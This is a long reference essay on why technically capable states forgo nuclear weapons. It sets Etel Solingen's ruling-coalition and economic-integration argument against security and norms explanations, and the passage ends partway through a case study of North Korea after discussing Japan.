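# Economic integration, ruling coalitions and the decision to forgo nuclear weapons

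## Why capable states forgo nuclear weapons, and the explanations on offer

Nuclear restraint is the decision by a state that could build nuclear weapons not to build them, or to stop trying. Most states with the necessary industry and scientists have made that choice, and political scientists disagree about why. The most common explanation is that these states faced no grave threat or had a powerful ally to protect them. Other scholars point to treaties and shared ideas about how a respectable state behaves, and a third group points to domestic politics. In this third group, Etel Solingen, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that governments whose supporters depend on exports and foreign capital tend to forgo nuclear weapons, while governments that rely on protected industry, the army and nationalism tend to pursue them.

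Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Ogilvie-White (1996), in *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?*, connects such forecasts with a belief that states will build the weapons as soon as the technology allows. The technology has spread further than the weapons. By 1996 some fifty-seven states were running or building power or research reactors, and about thirty had the industry and expertise to make nuclear weapons in a crash program, according to estimates collected by Sagan (1996) in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* Most states that started a program later abandoned it, according to *States' motivations to acquire or forgo nuclear weapons*, an article in the *Journal of Military and Strategic Studies*.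 Any such count is rough, since governments hide these programs and some may never have come to light.

Many of the states that forwent nuclear weapons faced security threats, which makes their decisions harder to explain. During the Cold War, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were all within reach of Soviet forces and had the means to build a bomb, but did not build one. South Korea and Taiwan, each with a hostile neighbor close by, began pursuing nuclear weapons but stopped. South Africa went further, assembling six weapons and then dismantling them.

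### What a program needs, and what the treaty asks

A weapons program needs a working explosive design and a means of delivery, but above all it needs fissile material. A state can produce this by enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 percent in natural uranium to around 90 percent, or by reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes also have civilian uses, which makes a state's intentions hard to judge. In a later review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Sagan concluded that scholars still lack robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power is related to the acquisition of weapons.

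Governments tried to permit civilian use of nuclear technology while forbidding military use. Their *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which fits only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. It must also accept safeguards (inspections and material accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all its peaceful nuclear activities.

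These members get two promises in return. Article IV offers them the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how for civilian purposes, and Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

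### How nuclear conduct came to carry an economic price

The NPT binds sellers as well as buyers. Under Article III, no member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. This left a gap, because a country outside the treaty could buy a reactor abroad, admit inspectors to that one site, and run a second, uninspected plant of its own.

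India's nuclear test of May 1974 pushed the exporting states to act, because the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear assistance immediately, and Sagan notes that New Delhi had not prepared for the cutoff. From 1975 the main exporters, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and West Germany, met in London to agree on common conditions of sale. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published its first guidelines in 1978. Each government applies these guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licenses.

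The United States put foreign aid at stake as well as nuclear trade. Congress adopted the Symington amendment in *Public Law 94-329* (1976). From 30 June 1976, it barred economic aid, military aid and military credits to any country that delivered or received enrichment or reprocessing technology, unless the recipient had placed all its nuclear fuel and facilities under IAEA safeguards and both sides had agreed to put the technology under multilateral management where available. The president could waive the ban only by certifying that ending the aid would seriously harm vital American interests and that he had reliable assurances that the country would not develop nuclear weapons.

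Congress tightened the rule on 4 August 1977 with the Glenn amendment, part of *Public Law 95-92* (1977). Safeguarded enrichment transfers remained exempt, but the buyer and seller of a reprocessing plant could now lose their aid even if the plant was open to inspectors, with a narrow exception for research. The amendment also cut off aid to any state that detonated a nuclear device, other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. The president could waive these new penalties more easily because he no longer had to vouch for the other country's intentions.

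The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required non-nuclear-weapon states that imported nuclear goods from the United States to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, so a buyer could no longer keep a second plant outside safeguards. The act also listed heavy-water production as sensitive technology, alongside enrichment and reprocessing. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so a country that has it can make plutonium without an enrichment plant.

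By the end of the 1970s, a government with nuclear ambitions could lose reactor fuel, technology, American aid and military credit. But these measures did not shut a country's ordinary exports out of the American market or bar private investment, and the threat of losing American aid did not affect governments that received none. Any risk to trade and investment came from how buyers, lenders or foreign governments might react to a nuclear program, and how much a government had to fear from that depended on how its country earned its income.

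### Import substitution and export-led growth

Poorer countries that wanted to industrialize after 1945 had two broad strategies. Under import substitution, a government uses tariffs and licenses to keep out foreign manufactures so that local firms can make the same goods for the home market. Argentina and Brazil did this for much of the mid-twentieth century. Under export-led growth, the government helps firms sell abroad, where they must match foreign competitors on price and quality. Taiwan and South Korea turned to this strategy in the 1960s.

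Suppose a television set costs $200 on the world market and a local factory cannot make one for less than $350. A 100 percent tariff raises the price of the imported set to $400, so the local factory can undercut imports. Its owner and workers gain, as do the state steel mill that supplies it and the officials who hand out import licenses. A shirt maker in the same country is worse off, because tariffs raise the price of her imported looms and dyes. If the government then cuts tariffs, lets the currency fall and steers credit to exporters, the shirt maker hires more staff, the banks and shipping firms that handle her orders do well, and the television factory probably closes.

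The two businesses also differ in how much foreigners can hurt them. A department store in Chicago can cancel its order for shirts overnight, whereas the television factory's customers have nowhere else to buy. Solingen's account of nuclear restraint builds on that difference. Real economies usually mix the two, however. South Korea promoted exports heavily while still keeping out many imports.

### Three explanations

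Sagan sorted the explanations for nuclear choices into what he loosely called three "models": security, norms and domestic politics. He believed that different cases had different causes, contrary to the near-consensus among American officials and scholars that security explained them all.

The security explanation comes from realism, which starts from the fact that no government stands above states, so each must see to its own defense. When a rival gets the bomb, a strong state builds one too, and a weak state looks for an ally that has one. In this account, nuclear weapons spread by chain reaction. The Soviet Union answered the United States; Britain and France answered the Soviet Union; China armed itself against American threats and later Soviet ones; India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. States that abstained either had no such rival or held a security guarantee, a stronger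 ally's promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Such a guarantee can replace a state's own weapons only if it is believable. De Gaulle asked Eisenhower in 1959 whether future American presidents would accept the ruin of American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. Sagan criticized the security explanation but did not dispute that it is the best one for the largest number of the states that built weapons.

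He objected partly to the method of scholars who, he thought, too often start from a nuclear decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. His test case is France, where the government began secret weapons research in December 1954 and the defense ministry released money for a prototype in May 1955, before the humiliation at Suez in 1956 that is usually said to have led France to build the bomb. And if doubts about American protection drove the French, they should also have driven the other capable states of Western Europe. A realist can answer that American troops on West German soil made the promise of protection more credible there, and that Washington had more leverage over Bonn than over Paris. This is a fair answer for West Germany, but it explains less about neutral Sweden and Switzerland. The political scientist Zachary Davis offered another defense of realism,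 arguing that states also forgo the bomb when they judge that having it would make them less safe. Ogilvie-White accepts that this helps to explain why the early forecasts were so wrong. Davis's argument also makes the theory harder to refute, since a state's concern for its security can now account for either choice.

Scholars who stress norms explain nuclear decisions by what the weapons mean to the people making them. Sagan compares the bomb to a national airline, which small and poor countries have founded at a loss because they believed that a modern state has one. In 1951 French planners said their first five-year plan was meant to ensure that "France will still be an important country" in ten years' time, and de Gaulle later treated the bomb more as proof of independence than as a defense against Moscow. On this view, the NPT changed what earned prestige. Ukraine's parliament declared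 in July 1990 that the country would not maintain, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, partly to assert its separateness from the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 of them, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Public support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993, but parliament voted to join the NPT in November 1994, and the last weapons left in June 1996. In Sagan's reading, having nuclear weapons would have put Ukraine in the company of France and China in the 1960s, but of Iraq and North Korea by the 1990s.

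The Ukrainian case shows how hard it is to pull the explanations apart. In 1993 the realist John Mearsheimer predicted that Ukraine would probably keep the weapons whatever other states did, and he was wrong. But Ogilvie-White describes the outcome as an exchange for American aid and security assurances, which a realist could claim as well. Sagan himself calls economic pressure clearly critical. His argument is that the treaty norm made a threat of collective sanctions believable, and made American money look like help in keeping a promise when it might have looked like a purchase. He concedes that nobody can know what Ukraine would have done without the NPT. (Russia's invasions of 2014 and 2022 have changed how many people judge the decision, but they cannot explain why Ukraine made it.)

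Domestic explanations start with the people inside a country who want the bomb. Sagan names the nuclear laboratories and power authorities, parts of the armed forces, and politicians who can win votes with it. Besides responding to foreign threats, these people play up the danger, lobby and supply the cost estimates. India is his main example. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war, yet India neither rushed to build its own nor consistently sought a guarantee from a nuclear power. It tested a device in 1974, at a low point in Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's popularity. Her defense minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the test, and nobody had asked the armed services how they would use such a weapon. This evidence is only suggestive, since Gandhi never explained her reasons to the scientists and later denied that domestic concerns had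 influenced her.

Domestic politics can also produce restraint. A new government can blame the program on its predecessors, or the program's backers can lose out to people with other interests. In this explanation, the NPT matters because it creates officials in foreign and defense ministries whose careers depend on preserving it. Sagan admitted in 1996 that the domestic explanation lacked a theory of when coalitions for the bomb form and when they win. To explain why Argentina and Brazil gave up their programs, he relied on Solingen's 1994 article "The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint" and credited new civilian governments backed by banks, exporting firms and state monetary agencies.

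## How the coalition argument works

South Korea and Taiwan faced much the same enemies in the early 1990s as in the 1960s, but in between, both governments explored nuclear weapons and then renounced them. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen 1994) sets out to explain such reversals, because a roughly constant threat cannot by itself explain a change in policy. Solingen accepted that governments care about security, but wanted to know why they protected it in such different ways and why the same country changed its approach over time.

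She checked several realist explanations against the record and found exceptions. Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and perhaps South Africa were all exposed to invasion, but only Israel held on to a nuclear option. Egypt and South Korea had rivals with nuclear programs but did not match them. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa turned back without a security guarantee, while North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Israel continued despite superpower backing. This last comparison is loose, since Moscow's commitment to Iraq was much weaker than an American garrison in South Korea. It shows that states can abstain without a guarantee, but it is weaker evidence about what a strong guarantee can do.

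Solingen called the states she studied "fence-sitters", meaning second-tier states that have not firmly committed themselves for or against nuclear weapons. The term describes a political stance, so it covers a country with a few laboratories as well as one with a hidden arsenal. She set out to explain why such states commit themselves against nuclear weapons, either by joining the NPT and obeying it or by joining a nuclear-weapon-free zone, an agreement in which the states of a region renounce the weapons together. She did not count a signature alone, since Iraq had ratified the NPT and then cheated. Her question therefore differs a little from the question of who builds a bomb. Israel, for example, could look more cooperative in her account by becoming more open to a regional zone, even if it kept its presumed arsenal.

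### Who belongs to each coalition

A ruling coalition consists of the groups whose support keeps a government in power. Solingen distinguished two kinds, largely by how their members earn a living. A liberalizing coalition seeks power through exports, foreign investment and access to world markets. It includes the shirt maker, the banks that finance her and the big industrial groups that can survive without tariffs. It also includes people with liquid assets, who have a strong influence on economic policy because they can move their money abroad. The central bank and other monetary agencies are its natural members inside the state. The coalition can also take in small firms that supply exporters, their skilled workers, and managers, engineers and scientists whose work depends on contacts in other countries.

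She preferred the word "liberalizing" to "liberal" because these governments usually open the economy slowly and selectively, and officials steer much of the process. They also need not allow free elections, so a general who courts foreign investors and jails his opponents can lead a liberalizing coalition.

An inward-looking coalition relies on protected industry, state enterprise, the military and nationalist or religious appeals. Its members include the owner of the television factory, state employees, unskilled workers, many small businesses, graduates without proper jobs, and politicians who depend on state firms for posts to hand out. Armed forces that import their weapons may also join, since austerity often hurts their budgets. In the Middle East and South Asia, militant religious movements have gained support from people who resent economic reforms as a foreign imposition. They usually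 blame the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty on condition that they cut deficits and subsidies.

Groups in the same coalition, such as steelworkers and clerics, may otherwise have little in common. Leaders hold such groups together by logrolling, in which each group backs the others' demands in return for support for its own. Leaders also need a national story that justifies paying for these demands. Solingen calls this mythmaking, a term borrowed from the political scientist Jack Snyder. Nuclear programs suit this purpose well. In a later lecture, *Why have some states opted for nuclear weapons*, Solingen noted that even a program's imaginary output can support nationalist myths.

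Both coalitions are ideal types, and most governments mix the two. Sometimes neither camp can win for long, as in Argentina for much of the period after 1945. Some groups also have no fixed view of the bomb. Solingen (1995), in *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, observed that officers in the conventional forces may accept nuclear parity with a rival more easily than parity in tanks and aircraft. A foreign government can gain their support by offering conventional weapons in return for nuclear restraint.

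### What a program costs abroad

Market linkage makes access to markets, capital or technology depend on conduct in another field. In Solingen's example, a firm that wants to import advanced computers has no obvious reason to care about nuclear inspections until the supplier's government refuses an export license because the firm's government has not accepted them. Linkage gives people who have never thought about nuclear strategy a stake in it. Because they can anticipate a penalty, they may act before it is imposed.

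If a liberalizing government pursues nuclear weapons, the losses could fall on many different groups of its supporters. Exporters could lose foreign customers and technology. Banks could find it harder to borrow abroad, and a finance ministry negotiating over debt could lose the goodwill of the United States, whose vote carries great weight in the IMF. Restraint brings debt relief, export markets, technology, food imports, aid and investment, which the government can use to keep its supporters content or attract new ones. The government also earns a reputation for predictability, which matters to companies deciding whether to build factories there.

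The same penalties do much less harm to an inward-looking government, whose firms sell mostly at home. A trade embargo may even rid the television factory of its last foreign competitors, if it does not need foreign parts. Sanctions can also give leaders an enemy to blame. For that reason, Solingen warned in *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her later book, that broad sanctions can help uncompromising leaders unite the country behind them.

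The American laws of the 1970s did not restrict most ordinary commerce, and Solingen herself, in her 1995 article, described the links between nuclear policy and access to foreign capital and technology as "mild but creeping". The argument therefore relies heavily on indirect costs, such as the risk that nervous lenders would withhold credit, which are harder to document than a cut in aid. It also requires that leaders believed in those costs at the time, which historians can check only where governments have opened their archives.

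### What a program does at home

Solingen argued that a liberalizing government has domestic reasons to want its nuclear weapons program gone, in addition to avoiding foreign penalties. If those penalties were its only reason, it would give up nuclear weapons reluctantly and only in return for something.

A nuclear program in an industrializing country is usually a large state enterprise. It employs thousands of people, buys from other state firms and often spends money without outside scrutiny. It can also be very expensive. By one estimate, a weapons program would have taken three-quarters of the total outlay in India's proposed Fourth Five-Year Plan. A finance minister who is trying to lower inflation and sell off state companies sees much of what he wants to cut in such a program, and its managers and suppliers are likely to be his political opponents.

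Giving up nuclear ambiguity helps a leader who wants to cut back the state. Inspectors need to know what each plant is for, so a government that admits them finds it harder to hide spending on its plants. The nuclear agency then shrinks or has to compete for money like any other department. State firms lose orders, while the central bank and the finance ministry gain influence over the budget. In Argentina and Brazil, governments that cut back the state in the 1980s and 1990s made deep cuts in the multibillion-dollar nuclear investments of the 1970s. In Israel, Prime Minister Levi Eshkol's attempts to rein in the nuclear program were also likely to weaken a project that had received unsupervised funds since David Ben-Gurion's time.

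Solingen denied that liberalizing coalitions simply trade the bomb for money. She wrote that they "perceive little inherent benefit in a policy of nuclear ambiguity", so a foreign loan may reward a decision that the government wanted to take anyway. It is hard for outsiders to tell when this is so, because a government keen to end its program has good reason to look reluctant and get paid for it. Solingen described a related tactic, "reverse conditionality", in which liberalizing governments point to the nationalists waiting to replace them and ask their creditors for easier terms. A payment is therefore poor evidence that a government needed one. Better evidence would come from a liberalizing government that closed its program without foreign pressure.

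One objection is that exporters do not want to be invaded either. If nuclear weapons prevent wars, they benefit the shirt maker as much as the steelworker. Solingen's 1995 reply, which resembles Davis's point, is that the bomb can also make a state less secure. As leaders came to see this, she argued, nuclear policy lost its place above ordinary politics, and groups began to judge it by their own interests. The reply works well for Argentina and Brazil, which had little to fear from each other. It is weaker for a country whose neighbor openly threatens to destroy it, because a deterrent might greatly benefit everyone there.

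### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how the parts of the argument fit together. (The formula and its numbers are this reference's own illustration and do not come from Solingen.) Let w be the outward-looking share of a government's supporters, from 0 to 1. Let p be the chance that a nuclear program costs the country its market access, and L the size of that loss. Let B be the nationalist gain from the program. The government forgoes the bomb when

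p × L × w > B × (1 − w)

The left side is the expected loss, which only the outward-looking supporters feel, and the right side is the nationalist gain, which only the others value. The results for L = 10 and B = 6 are as follows.

| Outward-looking share (w) | Chance of losing access (p) | Expected loss | Nationalist gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | Forgo |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 | Pursue |
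| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | Pursue |

The governments in the top two rows face the same penalty but depend on different coalitions for support. With these numbers, the decision changes when outward-looking groups make up about 55 percent of a government's support.

In the bottom row, the coalition is as outward-looking as in the top one, but the government goes ahead because it does not expect to be punished. With p at 0.1, the government would hold back only if the outward-looking share were at least about 86 percent. In this version of the argument, restraint therefore requires market linkage as well as a liberalizing coalition.

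The formula so far leaves out the domestic benefits of closing the program. Suppose that outward-looking supporters also gain 2 units from a smaller state sector and a sounder budget. In the bottom row, this raises the left side by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to 2.1, which exceeds 1.8, so the government now forgoes the bomb even though the foreign threat is weak. This extra term is much of what makes Solingen's claim original. If it is large, foreign pressure matters less than diplomats tend to think, but if it is close to zero, the government forgoes the bomb only as long as someone abroad is willing to impose the penalty.

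### How the argument differs from theories of trade and democracy

Solingen argues that trade's effect on peace depends on whether the groups that gain from it keep the government in power. This is narrower than the old idea that trade brings peace because countries that grow rich by trading have more to lose from conflict. In her account, trade need not have made the country as a whole richer, at least in the short run, and rivals need not trade with each other. South Korea had reason to protect its markets in America and Japan even if it never sold anything to North Korea.

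A country can also trade heavily under an inward-looking government. Saddam Hussein's Iraq depended on oil exports, but the state accounted for over 80 percent of the economy and could distribute the proceeds as it liked. Trade openness (exports plus imports divided by national income) is therefore an uncertain guide to the kind of coalition in power.

In a separate article, Solingen reported that wars and militarized conflicts between states had been nearly five times as frequent in the Middle East as in East Asia since 1965. She attributed this difference, too, to how leaders in each region kept themselves in power.

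Democracy was the more popular explanation when Solingen wrote in 1994. Many scholars had concluded that democracies rarely fight each other, so it seemed natural to expect them to cooperate over nuclear weapons too. Solingen set out the argument that two democracies should find it relatively safe to disarm together, because voters and legislatures restrain leaders, a free press makes cheating harder to hide, and new governments usually honor their predecessors' treaties. A democracy facing a dictatorship would have none of these assurances about its rival and might want a deterrent.

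But she concluded from the cases that political freedom was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreements on nuclear restraint. Elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on giving up their programs, while the military rulers of Argentina and Brazil began nuclear cooperation in 1980. A mixed group of often unstable Latin American governments had created a nuclear-weapon-free zone with the Treaty of Tlatelolco in the late 1960s. She allowed that economic liberalization may need democracy to last. If so, democracy and nuclear restraint could often appear together without one causing the other.

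### What *Nuclear Logics* added

Solingen's *Nuclear Logics*, published in 2007, develops the argument through nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East and compares it with explanations based on security, norms and institutions, and democracy. Its central term is the "model of political survival", the strategy by which leaders gain and keep power at home. In Solingen's summary, East Asian leaders staked their rule on economic growth through world markets, while those in the Middle East relied on self-sufficiency, home markets and nationalism.

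Paying more attention to leaders and less to interest groups helps explain countries at an early stage of export-led growth, where a president can stake his political future on exports before there are many exporters to lobby him. Solingen also considers losses beyond the economic costs of seeking nuclear weapons. A leader could damage his political position and his country's reputation, and he would give up whatever else the money might have bought.

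Solingen's other addition is to treat threats and alliances as forces that act on nuclear policy through domestic politics, which she describes as a filter. In the reply to her reviewers, she asks whether Japanese leaders see today's China, with its enormous foreign trade, as they saw Mao's China, which had no diplomatic relations with Japan. She also asks whether Iraq's leaders after Saddam Hussein see Iran as he did. Leaders consider a neighbor's intentions as well as its weapons and population, and their judgment of those intentions depends partly on what they want from the neighbor.

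A ruling coalition's economic strategy also shapes how an alliance affects its nuclear decisions. A government that wants growth through exports has good reason to choose an ally that offers a large market and enough protection to let it spend less on its own army. Once it depends on that ally, it is also more likely to give way when the ally objects to a nuclear program. A government that has built its rule on self-reliance has less to gain from the alliance and more to lose by giving way. North Korea pursued nuclear technology early on even though both China and the Soviet Union backed it. On this view, American pressure was a real cause of restraint, but its effect depended on who governed the country under pressure.

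Solingen also warns that a statistical analysis that leaves out domestic politics may attribute its effects to threats or alliances. The NPT raises a similar problem, since governments that had already decided against nuclear weapons would be the most willing to sign it. But the same warning applies to her own theory. South Korea had an export-led economy and an American alliance, and faced American threats at the same time, so a study that played down the threats would overstate the effect of the economy. She accepts that several causes pushed Japan in the same direction, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

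In 1994 Solingen linked a type of coalition to a type of policy. Treating domestic politics as a filter that can turn the same threat into different policies makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a scholar who already knows the outcome can usually find some domestic reason for it. Solingen, like Sagan, criticizes realists for explaining outcomes after the fact, and she wants them to say in advance how much danger would lead a state to seek nuclear weapons. By the same standard, scholars testing her theory need to identify the ruling coalition from evidence other than its nuclear policy.

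She mainly criticizes the strict version of realism, which explains states' behavior by the balance of power between them and leaves out domestic politics. But she considers her account compatible with neoclassical realism, whose supporters accept that domestic politics help shape how governments respond to outside threats.

### Where the theory applies and what would count against it

Solingen restricted the argument to fence-sitters in the period after the NPT, when governments and banks had begun to connect nuclear conduct with economic access. The five established nuclear powers had made their choices under different conditions, and in 1995 Solingen granted that competition over security explains those choices almost by itself. Starting with the treaty also helps in comparing the later cases. They all took place under the same international rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why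 some governments gave up their programs and others did not.

China is the clearest example of why the period matters. Its government built nuclear weapons before the loss of foreign capital and technology would have affected its plans for industry. In the terms of the worked example, p was close to zero. In 1994 Solingen raised a second difficulty with China, whose leaders by then wanted to be part of the world economy but resisted international rules on politics, security, human rights and the environment. She expected other countries to become less willing to accept this combination. That expectation has not held up well for China, which joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and became the world's largest exporter of goods without giving up one-party rule. It is difficult to punish a country with such a large market, and smaller countries cannot count on the same tolerance.

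Solingen called the connection between coalitions and nuclear policy "a pattern, not an infallible rule", and the strength of a coalition accounts for some of the exceptions. A secure liberalizing government can close a nuclear program quickly, but a weak one needs partners from the nationalist camp, and its opponents will accuse it of selling out to foreigners. If the IMF demands cuts so harsh that the government loses popular support, the nationalists may take power and keep the program. Solingen therefore urged lenders to make sure that the benefits of reform reached beyond bankers and exporters.

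Solingen looked at the states outside the original five nuclear powers that had considered a nuclear option in the previous three decades, and found none that had endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a nationalist coalition. The pattern is striking, but it covers few countries and depends on her own judgment of which coalition was in power. In *Mapping Internationalization*, she later compared ninety-eight coalitions in nineteen states between 1948 and 1993, sorting them into three types instead of two. The liberalizing coalitions, which she now called "internationalizing", tended to avoid weapons of mass destruction and started fewer international crises. They also opened their economies further to trade, but this is less informative because it is close to what the label means.

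In the last chapter of *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen set out four scenarios for the future, two that would support the theory and two that would contradict it. By the argument's logic, a securely liberalizing government that built nuclear weapons would count against the theory, as would an inward-looking one that truly gave them up. Solingen also described how a country with liberalizing leaders might still end up with nuclear weapons. An inward-looking coalition might replace those leaders, or a world recession might destroy the growth they depended on. The leaders might also appeal to nationalist feeling, misjudge it and end up committed to a program they never wanted.

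The theory predicts a change of coalition before a change in nuclear policy. Miscalculation is a harder problem, because a defender of the theory could dismiss any liberalizing government's bomb as a mistake. The order of events offers a partial check. Miscalculation would be a poor explanation if exporters and bankers were still the government's main supporters when it began the program, and it continued after the costs became clear.

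## East Asia compared: Japan, North Korea and the nine-case study

*Nuclear Logics* compares four East Asian states (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea) with five in the Middle East (Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya). Solingen follows them over about forty years from the late 1960s and tests five theories against each country's record: her own, realism, the theory that governments join institutions such as the NPT because they benefit from cooperation, the theory that shared norms shape what governments want, and explanations based on democracy. Applying every theory to every country makes it harder for a scholar to pick only the cases that support her own.

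Solingen found that most of the East Asian governments renounced nuclear weapons, with North Korea as the exception. Most of the Middle Eastern governments came under suspicion of seeking them, with Egypt as the exception in recent decades. These exceptions are important to the study's design because without them, any difference between the regions, such as oil or religion, would fit the outcomes equally well.

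A comparison of nine states can refute simple claims, since one insecure state that abstained is enough to show that insecurity does not always lead to the bomb. It also lets a scholar check the order of events in each country, but it offers too few combinations of causes to measure how much each one contributed. For example, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had defense treaties with the United States (Taiwan's lapsed at the end of 1979), and all three abstained. None of the other six had one, and among them only Egypt turned away from nuclear weapons before Libya did so in 2003. Guessing from American treaties alone would therefore give the right answer for most of the nine. To do better, Solingen's theory has to explain Egypt and Libya, or explain how the others reached their decisions.

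### Japan: growth under American protection

Yoshida Shigeru, prime minister for most of the years from 1946 to 1954, set Japan's course for decades. He accepted American bases and protection under a treaty signed in 1951, resisted American requests for large-scale rearmament, and concentrated on economic recovery through exports. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which governed without a break from 1955 to 1993, kept to this "Yoshida Doctrine". Solingen treats the alliance as part of the strategy, because it let Japan pursue growth through world markets without militarizing.

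Japan had other reasons to forgo nuclear weapons. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left much of the public with an aversion to them that became known as the "nuclear allergy". It deepened in 1954, when fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Article 9 of the constitution renounced war, and a 1955 law restricted nuclear work to peaceful purposes.

Japan's leaders opposed nuclear weapons less firmly than the public did. Prime Minister Kishi Nobusuke told parliament in 1957 that the constitution did not rule out nuclear weapons for self-defense. After China's first test in October 1964, Prime Minister Sato Eisaku privately told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have such weapons if others had them. President Johnson assured him of American protection in January 1965. In December 1967 Sato announced that Japan would not possess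 nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country, and early in 1968 he coupled these three principles with reliance on the American deterrent.

Meanwhile, officials studied what a Japanese bomb would involve. Four academics working for the Cabinet's research office reported in 1968 that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs without great technical difficulty. In a second report in 1970, they advised against doing so. They expected a program to isolate Japan diplomatically, cost a great deal and meet strong opposition at home, and they doubted that it could protect a population crowded into a few large cities. Foreign Ministry planners wrote in 1969 that Japan should stay non-nuclear for the time being but keep the economic and technical ability to make the weapons. Nakasone Yasuhiro, who headed the Defense Agency in 1970, later recalled a study there that estimated that developing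 nuclear weapons would take five years and cost 200 billion yen, but found that Japan had nowhere to test them.

These studies only partly support Solingen. Diplomatic isolation would have hurt a government that staked its future on exports. But the vulnerability of Japan's cities is a military consideration, and it fits the realist Zachary Davis's argument that a bomb can make its owner less safe. Solingen warns that the documentary record tends to favor realism, since leaders find it more respectable to cite reasons of state than their own political survival. The warning is fair, but it would also let a supporter of her theory discount almost any document that mentions security.

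Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but ratified it only in June 1976. Some LDP conservatives wanted to keep the nuclear option open, and officials held out for inspections no more intrusive than those in Western Europe. Solingen, who puts the delay at seven years, uses it to question how much the treaty mattered. Japan was already forgoing nuclear weapons before it ratified, so she asks whether its domestic politics would have led it to decide differently without the treaty. But the delay also shows that some influential members of the governing party did not regard the decision as final. Her claim that Japanese politics never produced a strong demand for nuclear weapons may still be right, since these members could want to keep the option without wanting the weapons themselves.

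The alliance was under strain in the same years. President Nixon told Asian allies in 1969 to do more for their own defense, and in 1971 he announced a visit to Beijing without consulting Tokyo. Solingen calls this period the alliance's lowest point and says Nixon and other officials signaled they would tolerate a Japanese bomb, and perhaps even encouraged one. If American protection alone had kept Japan from building a bomb, doubts about that protection should have strengthened the case for one, yet Japan went on to ratify the NPT.

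A realist can reply that the alliance survived. American troops stayed in Japan, Washington returned Okinawa in 1972, and President Gerald Ford reaffirmed the nuclear guarantee in August 1975, ten months before Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sato had also announced his three non-nuclear principles before Nixon took office. Japan therefore continued to forgo nuclear weapons despite serious doubts about the guarantee, but nobody knows whether it would have done so if the guarantee had ended.

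Solingen calls Japan's restraint "overdetermined" because the LDP's economic strategy, the alliance, the nuclear allergy and institutional limits together made it virtually inevitable. If several of these factors were each sufficient, Japan might have abstained even without its export strategy. Yet she also describes the Yoshida Doctrine as the "glue" that held the rest together. This stronger claim would need evidence that the other restraints depended on the strategy, and the public's aversion to nuclear weapons, at least, had little to do with exports.

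The LDP is also a debatable example of a liberalizing coalition. The party took money from big exporters, but it relied on rice farmers and shopkeepers for votes and protected both from competition. Its governments tightly controlled foreign investment well into the 1960s. Around 1970, exports and imports together equaled only about a fifth of national income, so Japan looks fairly closed when measured by trade openness. Its dependence on other countries is clearer from its energy imports. Japan bought nearly all its oil abroad, and the enriched uranium for its new power reactors came from the United States. A weapons program would have put the country's electricity at risk as well as its export orders.

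Japan continued to abstain after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Prime Minister Abe Shinzo, Kishi's grandson and a firm nationalist, had to shut down a debate about nuclear weapons after criticism from his own party, its coalition partner, the opposition and abroad. In a December 2017 article for East Asia Forum, Solingen cited Abe as evidence that even nationalist leaders had kept to nuclear restraint. She added that he was so eager to reaffirm the alliance that he became the first leader in the region to meet Donald Trump after the 2016 American election. Japan had plenty of fissile material by then. At the end of 2021 it owned about 46 tonnes of separated plutonium, with about 9 tonnes at home and the rest in Britain and France.

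### North Korea: self-reliance and the bomb

Kim Il Sung ruled North Korea from 1948 until his death in 1994. In 1955 he began to speak of *juche*, usually translated as self-reliance. It became the official ideology and justified a planned economy, a very large army and little trade outside the communist bloc. Kim had no private exporters or bankers among his supporters, so nobody at home stood to lose foreign customers because of a nuclear program.

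Solingen argues in her 2017 article that the Kim family used nuclear weapons as proof that self-reliance worked and as an excuse for ordinary North Koreans' hardships. She adds that the family saw them as protection against an uprising like those that removed Eastern Europe's dictators. The weapons could deter foreigners from helping an uprising, and the program's prestige may have helped keep the army loyal, though it is not obvious how the weapons would stop the protesters themselves.

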